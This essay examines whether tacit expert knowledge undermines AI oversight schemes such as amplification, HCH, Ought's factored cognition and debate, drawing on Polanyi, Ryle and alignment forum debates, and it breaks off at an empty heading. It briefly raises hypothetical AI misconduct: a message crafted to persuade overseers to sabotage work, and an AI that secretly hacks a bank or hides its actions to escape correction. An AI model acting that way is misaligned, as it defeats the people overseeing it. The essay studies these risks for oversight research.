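# Tacit Knowledge and Intuition in Oversight by Decomposition

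## What tacit knowledge is and how oversight by small steps works

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully state. Philosophers and psychologists have studied it for decades. Since about 2016 it has also mattered to proposals for supervising advanced AI by decomposition. These proposals split a hard question into many small ones, so that people can judge each small one even where nobody could judge the whole answer. The method relies on steps that people can write down and inspect, but people do not seem able to write down some of their best judgment in this way.

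A well-known case comes from Cambridge. Quanta Magazine's *Insights puzzle* (2016) retells a puzzle that *The Strand Magazine* printed in 1914. A street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the reader has to find the house where the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. P. C. Mahalanobis, then a student, solved it in a few minutes by trial and error and read it out to his friend Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was stirring a pan. According to the website of IMSc, a mathematics institute in Chennai, Ramanujan kept stirring and dictated a continued fraction (a number written as fractions nested inside fractions) whose successive terms solved the puzzle for longer and longer streets. Asked whether it had come in a flash, he replied that the solution was obviously a continued fraction; he had then asked himself which one, "and the answer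 came to my mind".

Other people can supply the missing steps. If the house is number m and the last house on the street is number n, the condition reduces to m² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by eight and adding one gives (2n + 1)² − 2(2m)² = 1. This is a case of Pell's equation, x² − 2y² = 1, whose solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2. The only solution that fits the street is house 204 of 288. A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan*, a post on the forum LessWrong (HCH is an idealised tree of human question-answerers), pointed to this route and argued that an experienced mathematician could see it within a minute. The commenter also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved every theorem in Ramanujan's early notebooks and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out each step. So the flash may have been practised reasoning done quickly. Either way, Ramanujan reported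 no steps that Mahalanobis could have checked.

### Polanyi's definition

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the idea of tacit knowledge its modern form. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he described skilled performance as following rules "not known as such to the person following them". *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts*, a paper from the London School of Economics, quotes this line to explain the concept. The shorter and more famous version, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued in 2009).

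Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained this by distinguishing "focal" from "subsidiary" knowledge. A cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscular adjustments. Knowledge of the ride is focal, and knowledge of the adjustments is subsidiary. Subsidiary knowledge is tacit to the extent that the person cannot say what they are relying on. Attending to the parts makes it harder to rely on them, which is why a player who looks at the bat misses the ball. It is also hard to reconstruct the whole from separate descriptions of its parts. British police in Polanyi's day had witnesses build a suspect's likeness by choosing eyes, lips and chins one at a time from a file of 550 facial features. The likeness served only as one clue among others, but a witness who had failed to recognise even a photograph of the suspect might still pick him out of an identification parade.

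Polanyi thought the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge could move. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and he granted that shifting attention to the particulars replaces tacit knowing with explicit inference to that extent. But he thought some tacit knowledge always remained, because each pupil has to discover alone the knack of putting the pieces together. How much remains in a given trade is an empirical question that his examples are not enough to answer.

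Four kinds of competence matter most for AI oversight:

- Mathematical insight is the ability to see what form an answer or a proof will take before working it out.
- Perceptual judgment is the reading of a case from its look, sound or feel, as when a radiologist senses at first glance that a scan is abnormal.
- Expert pattern recognition does similar work on situations. A chess master has a sense of who stands better before calculating any moves, where a beginner applies rules.
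- Research taste is skill at judging which problems, ideas and experiments will prove fruitful before the results are in. Polanyi's *Logic of tacit inference* puts scientific discovery in the same family as visual perception, because the scientist stops attending to the observations themselves and attends to the theory that makes them cohere.

Each of these tends to produce intuitions, which are judgments people reach without steps they can report. Intuitions are often also holistic, meaning that the expert judges the whole case at once rather than combining verdicts on its parts.

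### Finding, recognising and explaining

Stories like Ramanujan's combine three abilities that a person can have separately: finding an answer, recognising that it is right, and explaining it. Ramanujan found the answer and did not explain it. Mahalanobis could recognise that its first term was right, because it matched his own solution, and he was amazed by the rest. The LessWrong commenter could explain the answer a century later without having found it. Someone who can explain a thing may also fail to recognise it. Polanyi remarked that a medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and find the knowledge useless until practice at the bedside. A researcher who has many hunches may come up with the right idea along with five wrong ones, and be no better than anyone else at telling which one is right.

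Different methods of training AI draw on different members of this trio. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arranges tasks by what the human supervisor can do. If people can perform a task, a model can learn by imitating them. If they cannot perform it but can recognize a good result, as with a robot doing a backflip, the model can learn from their ratings. The paper compares these levels to the complexity classes P and NP, roughly the problems a computer can solve quickly and the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. In still harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even with an explanation attached, because the flaw is too subtle. Decomposition-based oversight is meant for these tasks. It tries to combine smaller acts of recognition, which people can perform, into a judgment that nobody can make directly.

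### Amplification and distillation

Amplification makes a weak question-answering system stronger by letting a person consult it many times. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who developed the idea, gave the example of a system that cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with a few seconds to spare asks it how to quantify solubility, and it answers that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre, and the system answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms. The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. The system supplied all the facts, while the person chose the questions and compared two numbers. These are local judgments, small decisions that someone can make without seeing the rest of a larger problem.

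A long consultation for every question is slow, so the second half of the method, distillation, trains a fast model to give straight away the answer that the slow process would have reached. The person then consults the improved model, and the cycle repeats. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the cycle into a training procedure with four processes running side by side:

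1. A person takes a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to the current model, and composes an answer from the replies. The system records every choice the person makes.
2. A second model learns to predict those choices, so that the person need not attend to every question.
3. This stand-in for the person, consulting the current model, answers many more questions.
4. The current model trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

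At first the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone. The model then learns to answer the questions that the person can answer unaided. This lets the person answer slightly harder questions by splitting them up, and the process repeats with harder questions each time.

Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where a given item ends up after many shuffles. The question of where the item is after 2k shuffles splits easily into where it is after k shuffles and where another k shuffles take it from there. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program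 split the questions in place of a person, and the researchers said the experiments did not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

Training keeps the questions and final answers and discards the steps between them. Christiano and colleagues expected that the trained model might therefore solve a problem quite differently from the person, using heuristics that treat it as a whole. They welcomed this because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be very inefficient. The scheme thus leaves room for the model to use something like intuition, but requires the answers the model learns from to come from steps that people can take.

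### HCH and Ought's workspaces

Christiano also described the ideal that this cycle approximates. Suppose Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, which consults further copies, without end. This is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but it gives theorists a definite case to argue about. If an endless tree of people could not answer a question well, there is little reason to expect a model trained to imitate the tree to do so. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asked whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works although humans fundamentally cannot understand it. The LessWrong discussion used Ramanujan as a test case. Its opening post granted that explicit verbal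 steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results but doubted that they could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small, mostly independent tasks. It was the main project of Ought, a non-profit research organisation, around 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes at a computer, a person can look things up, calculate and weigh considerations, but cannot learn enough of an unfamiliar field of physics to answer a technical question about it. The thought experiment then adds 100 assistants, who are copies of the same person running much faster, with 15 minutes of subjective time each. Each assistant has 100 assistants too. Two levels down, the tree holds 10,101 people who do about 2,500 hours of thinking in total, with each person working for at most 15 minutes.

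In Ought's practical set-up, each question had its own workspace. One person opened it and made what progress they could in about 15 minutes, either answering the question or asking subquestions. Each subquestion opened a new workspace for someone else, and a budget limited the size of the tree of workspaces. The only information that entered a workspace was its question and the answers to its subquestions. If material was too long to include in a message, such as a whole book, the message contained a pointer to it.

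The isolation is deliberate. Someone who works on a problem for a month builds up understanding that they never write down. A series of strangers cannot do that, so any understanding the tree accumulates has to be in its written questions and answers, where models can learn from it and other people can read it. This is the most direct attempt of all the schemes to do without tacit knowledge of the problem, though the strangers still bring whatever they learned before they arrived.

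### Debate

In debate, two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, so one side's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the choice of a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions many other relevant considerations, such as the beaches and the season. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it, chosen by opponents who each have every reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case.

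The judge may have very little to do, as an example from arithmetic shows. Alice states how many primes there are below roughly a billion, and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, so is her count for at least one half, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half again. After about 30 rounds they disagree over a single number, and the judge only has to check some sums and test whether that number is prime. If the debaters are perfect, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE this way, a very large class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. When people judge debates in ordinary language, the method depends on the empirical assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

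Results with human judges are encouraging but still far from that ideal. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% on their prior beliefs to 57.6% after a debate, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer brought no such gain. With weighted voting among several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When weaker language models were the judges, debate brought no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes lowered accuracy. People may have some knowledge or skill that those models lack, but we can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether it is tacit.

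### The claim about small judgments

Amplification, HCH and debate all rest on the claim that designers need to trust people only on small, easy, local judgments. Designers have to trust a person to see that 2 kilograms is more than 360 grams, or that two subtotals add up to a total, but they don't have to trust that person's overall impression of whether an AI's answer is correct. If the claim holds, a bad answer must have passed through some step that a person endorsed, and others can go back and find that step.

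Tacit competence could undermine this claim in two ways. First, the expertise may be lost when the task is split. A problem set halfway through a mathematics textbook is manageable for a reader who has worked through the earlier chapters, but may be hopeless for a series of people with 15 minutes each. Translation raises the same difficulty, because the sense of a phrase can depend on the whole text. Second, the small judgments may still require the expertise without anyone noticing. Someone had to think of asking about grams per litre. When Christiano and colleagues imagined an AI-assisted comparison of two public transit designs, helpers estimated costs and usage separately, but a person still decided how to combine the findings. If such choices draw on skill that the person cannot state, overseers are still relying on intuition, in judgments so small that they don't notice it.

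People take four broad views of this problem. Some think that breaking up a task loses the expert's knowledge, because experts can use that knowledge only when they see the whole case. Others think that every small step still depends on tacit judgment, since even applying a rule takes a skill that no further rule supplies. A third group is more hopeful and thinks that enough explicit steps can reproduce what intuition does, even if the process is far slower. A fourth group would leave the expert's or machine's intuition intact, without breaking it into steps, and check its results.

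## The view that breaking a task up loses the expert's knowledge

Paul Christiano granted the main point of this view while defending decomposition, writing that some human abilities do not break down into pieces. His example, which he credited to Wei Dai, a detailed critic of his proposals, was translation. A person who has seen many English phrases alongside their French translations, and has learned to predict one from the other, may have no access to this knowledge except by using it. They can translate a sentence, but they cannot separate out the part of the skill that deals with the third word and give it to someone else.

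An idiom shows how splitting a task can lose an expert's knowledge. A French speaker who reads "Marie m'a posé un lapin hier soir" translates it as "Marie stood me up last night", because *poser un lapin à quelqu'un* means to leave someone waiting. If each word or two goes to a different person, one reports that *posé* means "put", another that *un lapin* is a rabbit, and a third that *hier soir* is last night. Whoever combines the answers gets something like "Marie put a rabbit on me last night". Each local judgment was correct and the error came from the split, so anyone who goes back through the tree of subtasks looking for a faulty answer will not find one.

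A cleverer split might help, but someone would have to suspect that *poser* and *lapin* form an idiom before looking it up, and *lapin* on its own gives no reason to. The same words can also be literal, as in "Le magicien a posé un lapin sur la table", which is about a real rabbit. Fluent readers separate the two cases without noticing. Checking every run of neighbouring words would catch the idiom, but it would take 36 checks for an eight-word sentence, and whoever checked the crucial run would again be using their French on a whole phrase. Ought considered a similar scheme, in which workers compute the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of its sub-phrases. It expected the computation to be intractable, and thought that finding the right decomposition would be much harder than the original task.

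Christiano proposed splitting even material that one person could easily take in whole, such as a sentence, for the sake of safety. A long or complicated message might contain what he called an attack, such as a clever argument that persuades the reader to sabotage the work. Showing the message to ten copies of the reader would not help, because the same argument would persuade them all. He therefore wanted nobody in the tree to see anything complicated enough to contain an attack.

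Christiano measured the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a person choosing questions at random, by many ordinary methods, would choose Q. One of those methods is to pick a question and then one of its subquestions. A subquestion is therefore simpler than its parent if many parents could have led to it. For example, "When did this happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. By his estimate, if each question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion has to omit about five bits of information about its parent. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰.

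The loss is hard to avoid because the method protects the overseer by removing context, which the translator needed. Christiano wrote that after enough rounds, the system might know no French at all and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He called what remained an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries. Groups of such overseers would never solve some problems that a single person can. He thought this might be acceptable if the remaining simple steps, combined often enough, still allowed arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning, and if the system could learn what it lacked from books and experts.

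### A skill that no procedure can split

Christiano had already stated the difficulty mathematically in 2016. He defined an obstruction as a division of the available policies (rules that turn inputs into actions) into two groups, such that amplifying a policy from the first group never gives one as good as any in the second. In his example, his brain encodes a random function f, which takes a string of zeros and ones of any length and returns a single zero or one. People can learn the value of f for a string only by reading him the string, at one bit per second, and hearing his answer.

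Suppose the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, so that he can hear at most N bits. Put into the first group every policy that a computer could carry out if it had the values of f for strings of up to N bits. The argument then takes two steps:

1. Amplifying one of these policies uses only the policy itself and whatever Christiano contributes in N seconds. The values of f for strings of up to N bits are enough to simulate both, so the amplified policy belongs to the first group too.
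2. Those values carry no information about f for a string of N + 1 bits, because a random function assigns every string its value independently. A policy that needs even one of the longer values lies outside the group, and no number of rounds will reach it.

With N = 10, for instance, there are 2,047 strings of ten bits or fewer, counting the empty one. Someone who had collected the values of all of them would still have to guess the value of every 11-bit string.

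Christiano thought that how much losing f matters depends on what it contains. If f is just random bits, people lose nothing, since other random bits would do as well. If it holds important information about his values, he thought the loss tolerable, because an AI with a minimal grasp of what people want could still leave them in control and learn the rest later. The worst case is that f holds information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because an AI without it might lose out to a competitor that had it. Expert skill, such as a radiologist's first glance or a translator's ear, falls under this last case, so a system that gives it up loses performance that a competing system may keep.

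Some tasks that depend on the whole input can still be decomposed. One example is computing the parity of a string of bits, which is 0 if the string contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. Someone who knows every bit except one knows nothing about the parity, because the missing bit could make it either 0 or 1. But people can still split up the work. Given 10110010, one person works out that the first half, 1011, has an odd number of ones, and another works out that the second half, 0010, does too. A third person, told only these two results, concludes that the whole string has an even number. By halving the string repeatedly, a large enough team could compute the parity of a string of any length without any member looking at more than two bits.

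Parity splits well because one bit summarises everything that half the string contributes to the answer, whereas half an input to a random function has no such summary. Real skills lie somewhere in between. No brain could store a truly random function of arbitrarily long strings, and French has plenty of structure, much of it set out in grammars and dictionaries, so Christiano's proof does not establish that decomposition must lose a translator's skill. But a translator who learned from examples may be unable to state that structure, just as someone could memorise the parity of thousands of strings without realising that it had to do with odd and even numbers. The practical worry is that a way to split the skill exists but nobody in the tree can find it. Ought made the same distinction. Its workspaces could in principle run any algorithm, so if they failed at a problem, it would be because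 people could not come up with the right algorithm by composing short tasks.

### From translation to understanding a request

Dai argued that splitting would damage much besides translation. Before a person can split a request, they have to work out what it means, and the knowledge they use to do this may be as hidden from them as the translator's knowledge of French. Natural language is full of ambiguity, and people who know a language only shallowly often miss a sentence's second meaning. An overseer who had learned only from small pieces would take requests too literally without realising it.

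Dai described what being helpful seems to involve from the inside. One builds a picture of the user from all the available information and from existing assumptions about people, uses it to interpret the request, and then looks for a course of action that balances several considerations. Introspection reveals little about those assumptions, how one builds the picture, or the sense of how to balance the considerations. Dai thought the same was probably true of competence in general, meaning knowledge of how to do what one is trying to do.

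If Dai is right, a system that has lost its knowledge of French will translate badly, but one that has lost much of its ability to understand requests will split every question badly, including those it asks in order to learn French. Dai made two objections to Christiano's suggestion that the system could learn from outside sources. First, overseers who contribute only literal-minded steps add little, so it is unclear why designers should not apply ordinary machine learning to those sources directly. Second, if the source is a human expert, the original dilemma returns, because long exchanges might manipulate the expert and short ones leave out what the system needs to learn.

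Christiano's reply concerned safety more than skill. Dai had imagined an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. He thought a capable system could probably avoid it, and that it need not be disastrous as long as the system was not hiding its actions to escape correction. He agreed that Dai's concerns mattered, mostly for whether the system would be competent enough, but he left the claim about lost skill largely unanswered.

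Their exchange also included a small example of the problem. To illustrate how a group could go wrong through innocuous steps, Christiano had described one that first asks what the user wants and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Dai assumed that the first answer would include some uncertainty about the user's values, because leaving it out seemed too obvious a mistake, so he thought Christiano was making a subtler point. Another reader had also misunderstood the passage, and Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had. They cleared up the misunderstanding by writing back and forth. Ought's basic set-up, with one question in and one answer out, doesn't allow that. Ought did suggest a variant in which people could ask for clarification, but they would first have to notice that a question was unclear.

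### Understanding that takes longer than one workspace

A person can take in a whole sentence at once, but some problems require understanding that takes months to build. For example, a reader attempting a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook relies on concepts and habits picked up in the earlier chapters. Ought's tentative plan was to have workers translate the relevant pages into large linked structures that spelled out the meaning of each statement, so that later workers could ask whether one statement implied another. Ought admitted that it was unclear how to replace the reader's gradual learning, and compared the plan to older AI research that tried to write intelligence down as explicit symbols and rules. It hoped to succeed where that research had failed because it could accept decompositions that would take an exponential amount of work to carry out. Nobody would run them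 in full, since trained models would approximate their results with much less computation.

In Christiano's harsher version, each worker has one day and has never come across calculus, and together they must produce a very good textbook on general relativity. There may be no sequence of lessons that would bring any of them to understand the theory within a day. If not, the understanding has to be spread across a great many people, none of whom possesses it, and they still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. A worker writing a sentence about why clocks run slower near a massive body can check the grammar and perhaps the arithmetic, but can't tell if a sentence that looks fine will mislead the student. Christiano said this "sounds like a hard problem", and thought that the usual approaches to collaboration mostly didn't address it.

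Although thousands of books cover the calculus and relativity in these examples, no single worker has the time to absorb them and develop a feel for the subject. Giving workers more time in each workspace would fix this, but a worker who spends three years on relativity becomes an ordinary expert with unstated knowledge, and the designers must again trust that person's overall judgment.

The Ramanujan argument concerns finding results as well as explaining them. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan* imagines an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Christiano hoped that HCH would know everything such a machine knew while using only a fixed multiple of its computation. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since confirmed most of them, but the post's author knew of nobody who had worked in his style. An HCH in the same position could check the machine's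 theorems without knowing what had led the machine to expect them. One commenter guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover first, and that the computation required could grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the original computation. Another proposed that HCH could treat any computation it lacked the resources to understand as suspect. That would be safer, but it would probably mean refusing to use the machine.

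The commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan* who traced the street puzzle to Pell's equation thought that stories like this make Ramanujan seem too mysterious. When G. H. Hardy visited Ramanujan in hospital and remarked that his taxi's number, 1729, was dull, Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). According to Bruce Berndt, Ramanujan had written this in a notebook before he came to Cambridge. The commenter put such feats down to hundreds or thousands of hours spent in one area of mathematics, and concluded that anyone who could imitate today's Fields medallists could imitate Ramanujan.

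This seems right about Ramanujan, but it barely strengthens the case for decomposition, because thousands of hours of practice are no easier to fit into a 15-minute workspace than a flash of insight. How much is lost depends on who is in the tree. If everyone in it were a Ramanujan, they would bring all that practice to every question and could lose only the understanding that each of them would have built up about the problem. Under Christiano's stricter scheme, where each person answers only very simple questions, much of the practice would go unused too.

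Rohin Shah's survey, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, gives a more general form of the argument. Sceptics doubt factored cognition because complex tasks seem to need a large amount of context, intuitions formed from the whole problem, or "inexplicable flashes of insight". The people in the tree could get round this by simulating an arbitrary computer program step by step, but they would be following instructions without knowing what they led to, and any guarantee about the result would be lost. Shah replies that people are allowed to use a heuristic "just because it works", so the tree could use an expert's insights without explaining them. *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues* grants that expert Go players use a lot of intuition, but finds it plausible that decomposition could match or beat them. Shah's reply depends on someone being able to see that the heuristic works.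 That is easy in Go, where every game ends in a win or a loss, and much harder in a field where results take years.

### Knowledge that nobody asked for

People who split problems well choose parts with short answers. A chess player deciding on a move might ask how good it would be to put the bishop on e5. If the opponent could then force a disaster, the player needs only the answer "terrible", not the details. An hour spent thinking about the position without a specific question would produce many small discoveries that nobody could sum up so briefly.

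Hiding the details has a drawback, which Steve Byrnes described in a comment on an essay about this principle. Byrnes pictures human understanding as a very large number of routines running side by side. Most do nothing most of the time, but each interrupts when a particular situation arises. These interruptions let people get by with imperfect rules. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac because other routines catch the exceptions. Separate routines interrupt when a file path appears, when the program draws windows and buttons, and when it calls on the operating system directly.

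Similarly, a team member may sit silently through most of a meeting until a colleague suggests an idea, then say that they tried it last week and it didn't work. In factored cognition, Byrnes wrote, the same person arrives, presents a report and leaves. If a worker answers "yes" when asked whether some code will run on a Mac, and another worker three levels up then decides to add a file path, the person who would have objected has gone. The mistake can happen without anyone giving a wrong answer, because nobody knows there is another question to ask.

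A designer could add a step in which a new person looks at each plan and lists what might go wrong. This would recover some of the lost warnings, but the new person would need to see much of the plan, and the more they saw, the less the scheme would rely on small, local judgments. Debate handles this problem better than a tree of isolated workspaces because the opposing AI can raise an objection that the judge would never have thought to ask about, and the judge only has to recognise that the objection is good.

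Byrnes was only "cautiously pessimistic", and offered a theory of the brain and some familiar experiences rather than an experiment. The essay's author agreed that the problem was real, though perhaps solvable, and reported a similar experience: working on a hard question felt like waiting for the right explanation to turn up, and the author deliberately split the question only at the top level.

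### One part that will not split

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the broadest case against decomposition in a 2022 post that he labelled an uncharitable rant rather than his considered opinion. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and argued that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen employees would know how badly people split up intellectual work. He also cited Ought's relay experiments, in which people worked on programming puzzles in short turns.

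Wentworth accepted that some work splits well, as on production lines and in competitive markets with interchangeable products. But he objected that supervising advanced AI requires people to split nearly everything, recursively, and that a single part they cannot split is enough to block the whole. If each part has a 99% chance of splitting cleanly, and the chances are independent, there is about a 37% chance that all 100 parts of a project will. However, a part that no one can split does no harm if one person can handle it safely, as a translator might handle a single sentence, or if there is another route to the answer.

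Most of the replies were about whether human organisations are good evidence. Dai pointed out that economists usually trace the inefficiencies of firms and markets to people's conflicting interests, whereas the copies in HCH would want the same thing and their labour would in theory be free. Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still need to pass on information. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and they had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic where the housemates trusted each other completely but still spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks. They saved most of that time by charging each other a dollar for every "microcovid", a unit of infection risk. Each housemate could then judge from the price how much a risk would matter to the others, which they had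 not been able to do through goodwill alone.

Shah raised two further differences. A single AI model could fill every position in the tree, so designers would have to devise an elaborate method of collaboration only once. The tree would also be enormous. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Wentworth accepted the first point but thought its supporters should already be testing such methods on people. In response to the second, he said bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

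These replies deal mainly with politics, incentives and cost, and removing those would not give workers the context they lack. Shah, who had predicted that the relay experiments would be very slow, remarked that explaining a hard problem is difficult even between two copies of the same person, one of whom knows the answer. A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams came closest to the question of tacit knowledge. The commenter wrote that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge of the whole design. For example, the best way to solve a problem with a laser is sometimes to change the algorithm, and a person who knows only about the laser will not think of that. The commenter said the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred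 who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

Another commenter objected that nearly all startups that sell for more than $100 million have over 100 employees, so dividing up work evidently works. Wentworth replied that nobody doubts a hundred people can do more than one person can. Factored cognition also requires that none of them do a large share of the thinking, and a successful company is weak evidence that this is possible if some of its staff have spent years learning how the whole product fits together.

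## The view that every small step still depends on tacit judgment

Even if a team splits a hard question without losing anything, and every part reaches somebody who can answer it, that person still has to read and understand the small question and see what follows from the replies to any subquestions. On this view, written instructions can never fully replace that work, because using instructions takes skill.

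The idea is much older than AI. Philosophers usually defend it with a regress argument. They argue that if all skill consisted in knowing rules or facts, applying each rule would require another rule.

### Three regress arguments

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), told the story of a tortoise who dares Achilles to make it accept a simple piece of geometry. The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It will not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. It does so, and then points out that he now needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still writing, and his notebook holds a thousand and one steps. Carroll drew no moral,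 but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Someone can accept A and B without seeing that Z follows.
2. Suppose that what they lack is always a further statement, in this case C.
3. They can accept A, B and C and still not see that Z follows from all three, so they also need D.
4. The same is true of every longer list.
5. Accepting statements is therefore never enough. At some point a person has to draw the conclusion.

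Fifty years later, in a lecture in London, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, turned the story against the belief that cleverness consists in knowing truths. A strong chess player could teach a weak one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The weak player might recite them all and still play badly, because the right maxim does not occur to him at the right moment or because he cannot see how to apply it. Ryle repeated the argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In outline:

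1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule for it, and does so intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly.
3. So the person must first consider a rule for considering rules, and another before that, without end.
4. Nobody could then begin any intelligent act.
5. People do act intelligently, so acting intelligently cannot always depend on consulting rules first.

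Ryle compared this to a world where nobody has any money, and so nobody can get a loan.

Polanyi reached a similar conclusion by thinking about what it takes to understand something. In *Logic of tacit inference* he held that explicit knowledge has to rely on someone tacitly understanding and applying it:

1. Words, formulas and maps are no use until someone understands them and sees how they bear on the case in hand.
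2. Written guidance on how to understand them is more of the same, and somebody has to understand that too.
3. Any explicit knowledge that people use therefore rests on some understanding that they have not made explicit.

A worker in one of Ought's workspaces has to understand a question, follow any instructions that came with it and draw a conclusion, so all three arguments apply.

None of them implies that skill cannot be put into words. Ryle thought one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person succeeds, and cited cookery books and Aristotle's logic as examples. But he thought such rules come after the skill and mostly help learners, and he called them "banisters for toddlers". His regress shows only that the reader needs some skill too, so it does not support the claim that expertise disappears when someone writes it down.

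### Replies to Ryle

Many philosophers think Carl Ginet answered Ryle in 1975. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ginet denied that people have to call a fact to mind to use it. Someone who turns the knob and pushes the door as they leave a room shows that they know it opens that way, without having to say so to themselves. If knowledge can guide action directly, nobody has to consult a rule first, and the regress doesn't start.

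Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson built on this reply in 2001 to argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, someone who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. They also denied that everything people do takes know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how, unlike a clumsy person who tumbles by accident. If a thought can also come to mind unintentionally, as when a driver notices a red light and brakes, then having the thought takes no know-how either, and the regress ends there. Stanley later added that if using a fact takes know-how, using know-how should take more know-how, so Ryle's own view would also lead to a regress.

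An obvious objection is that someone can watch a swimmer, learn that this is a way to swim, and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson answered that knowing how to swim requires knowing this fact in a distinctively practical way. Critics find this obscure, or suspect that knowing a fact in a practical way is just know-how under another name.

In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) objected to Stanley and Williamson's examples of Hannah, who digests food and might win a lottery without knowing how to do either. Noë replied that these are not things she does, since digestion goes on inside her and a lottery win happens to her. Calling a fact to mind can be something she does even if it is unconscious. Noë also proposed another regress. To grasp a statement, people have to understand its concepts, and if understanding a concept always meant grasping further statements, nobody could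 grasp any. Understanding "red" more likely means being disposed to apply the word to red things.

Brian Weatherson's *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016) gives the reply that matters most for decomposition. Stanley had argued that bringing knowledge to mind is automatic, so people can do it well or badly but not intelligently or stupidly. Weatherson imagines someone asking Suzy whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill has invited Jack, who usually spoils parties, but Suzy remembers that he is away in Ohio and says the party will succeed. It was smart of her to think of Jack, and it would have been stupid to worry about an alien invasion, even though she does not decide beforehand what comes to mind.

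Another of Weatherson's characters, Bob, is stuck on a puzzle about functions on the rational numbers. He knows that such puzzles often get easier when restated in terms of pairs of whole numbers, and he would say so at once if asked. But nobody asks and the idea never occurs to him, so he never solves the puzzle. In a tree of workspaces, another worker could ask Bob, but that worker would need the skill Bob lacks. Debate again does better, since the AIs choose what to bring up and, as Weatherson says of witty replies, recognizing that someone else's reply is clever is much easier than coming up with one.

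*Skill* (Stanley and Williamson, 2017) later described skill as a disposition to gain the right knowledge at the right moment. Good cricketers, for example, use the motion of the bowler's arm to judge where the ball will go before the bowler releases it. Stanley and Williamson think this account avoids a regress because a disposition need not itself be a skill. A glass is disposed to break, but breaking is not a skill. They accept, however, that nobody can fully express such knowledge in general terms, because it is about a particular ball at a particular moment. A person who had only a formula would still have to apply it to the case.

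The view that skill consists entirely in knowing facts makes less difference to oversight than one might expect. Even if it is true of a radiologist's skill, many of the facts may be of the form "that shadow is abnormal". A colleague looking at the same scan could learn from this, but a worker who read it in a message without seeing the scan could not.

### Expertise as intuition

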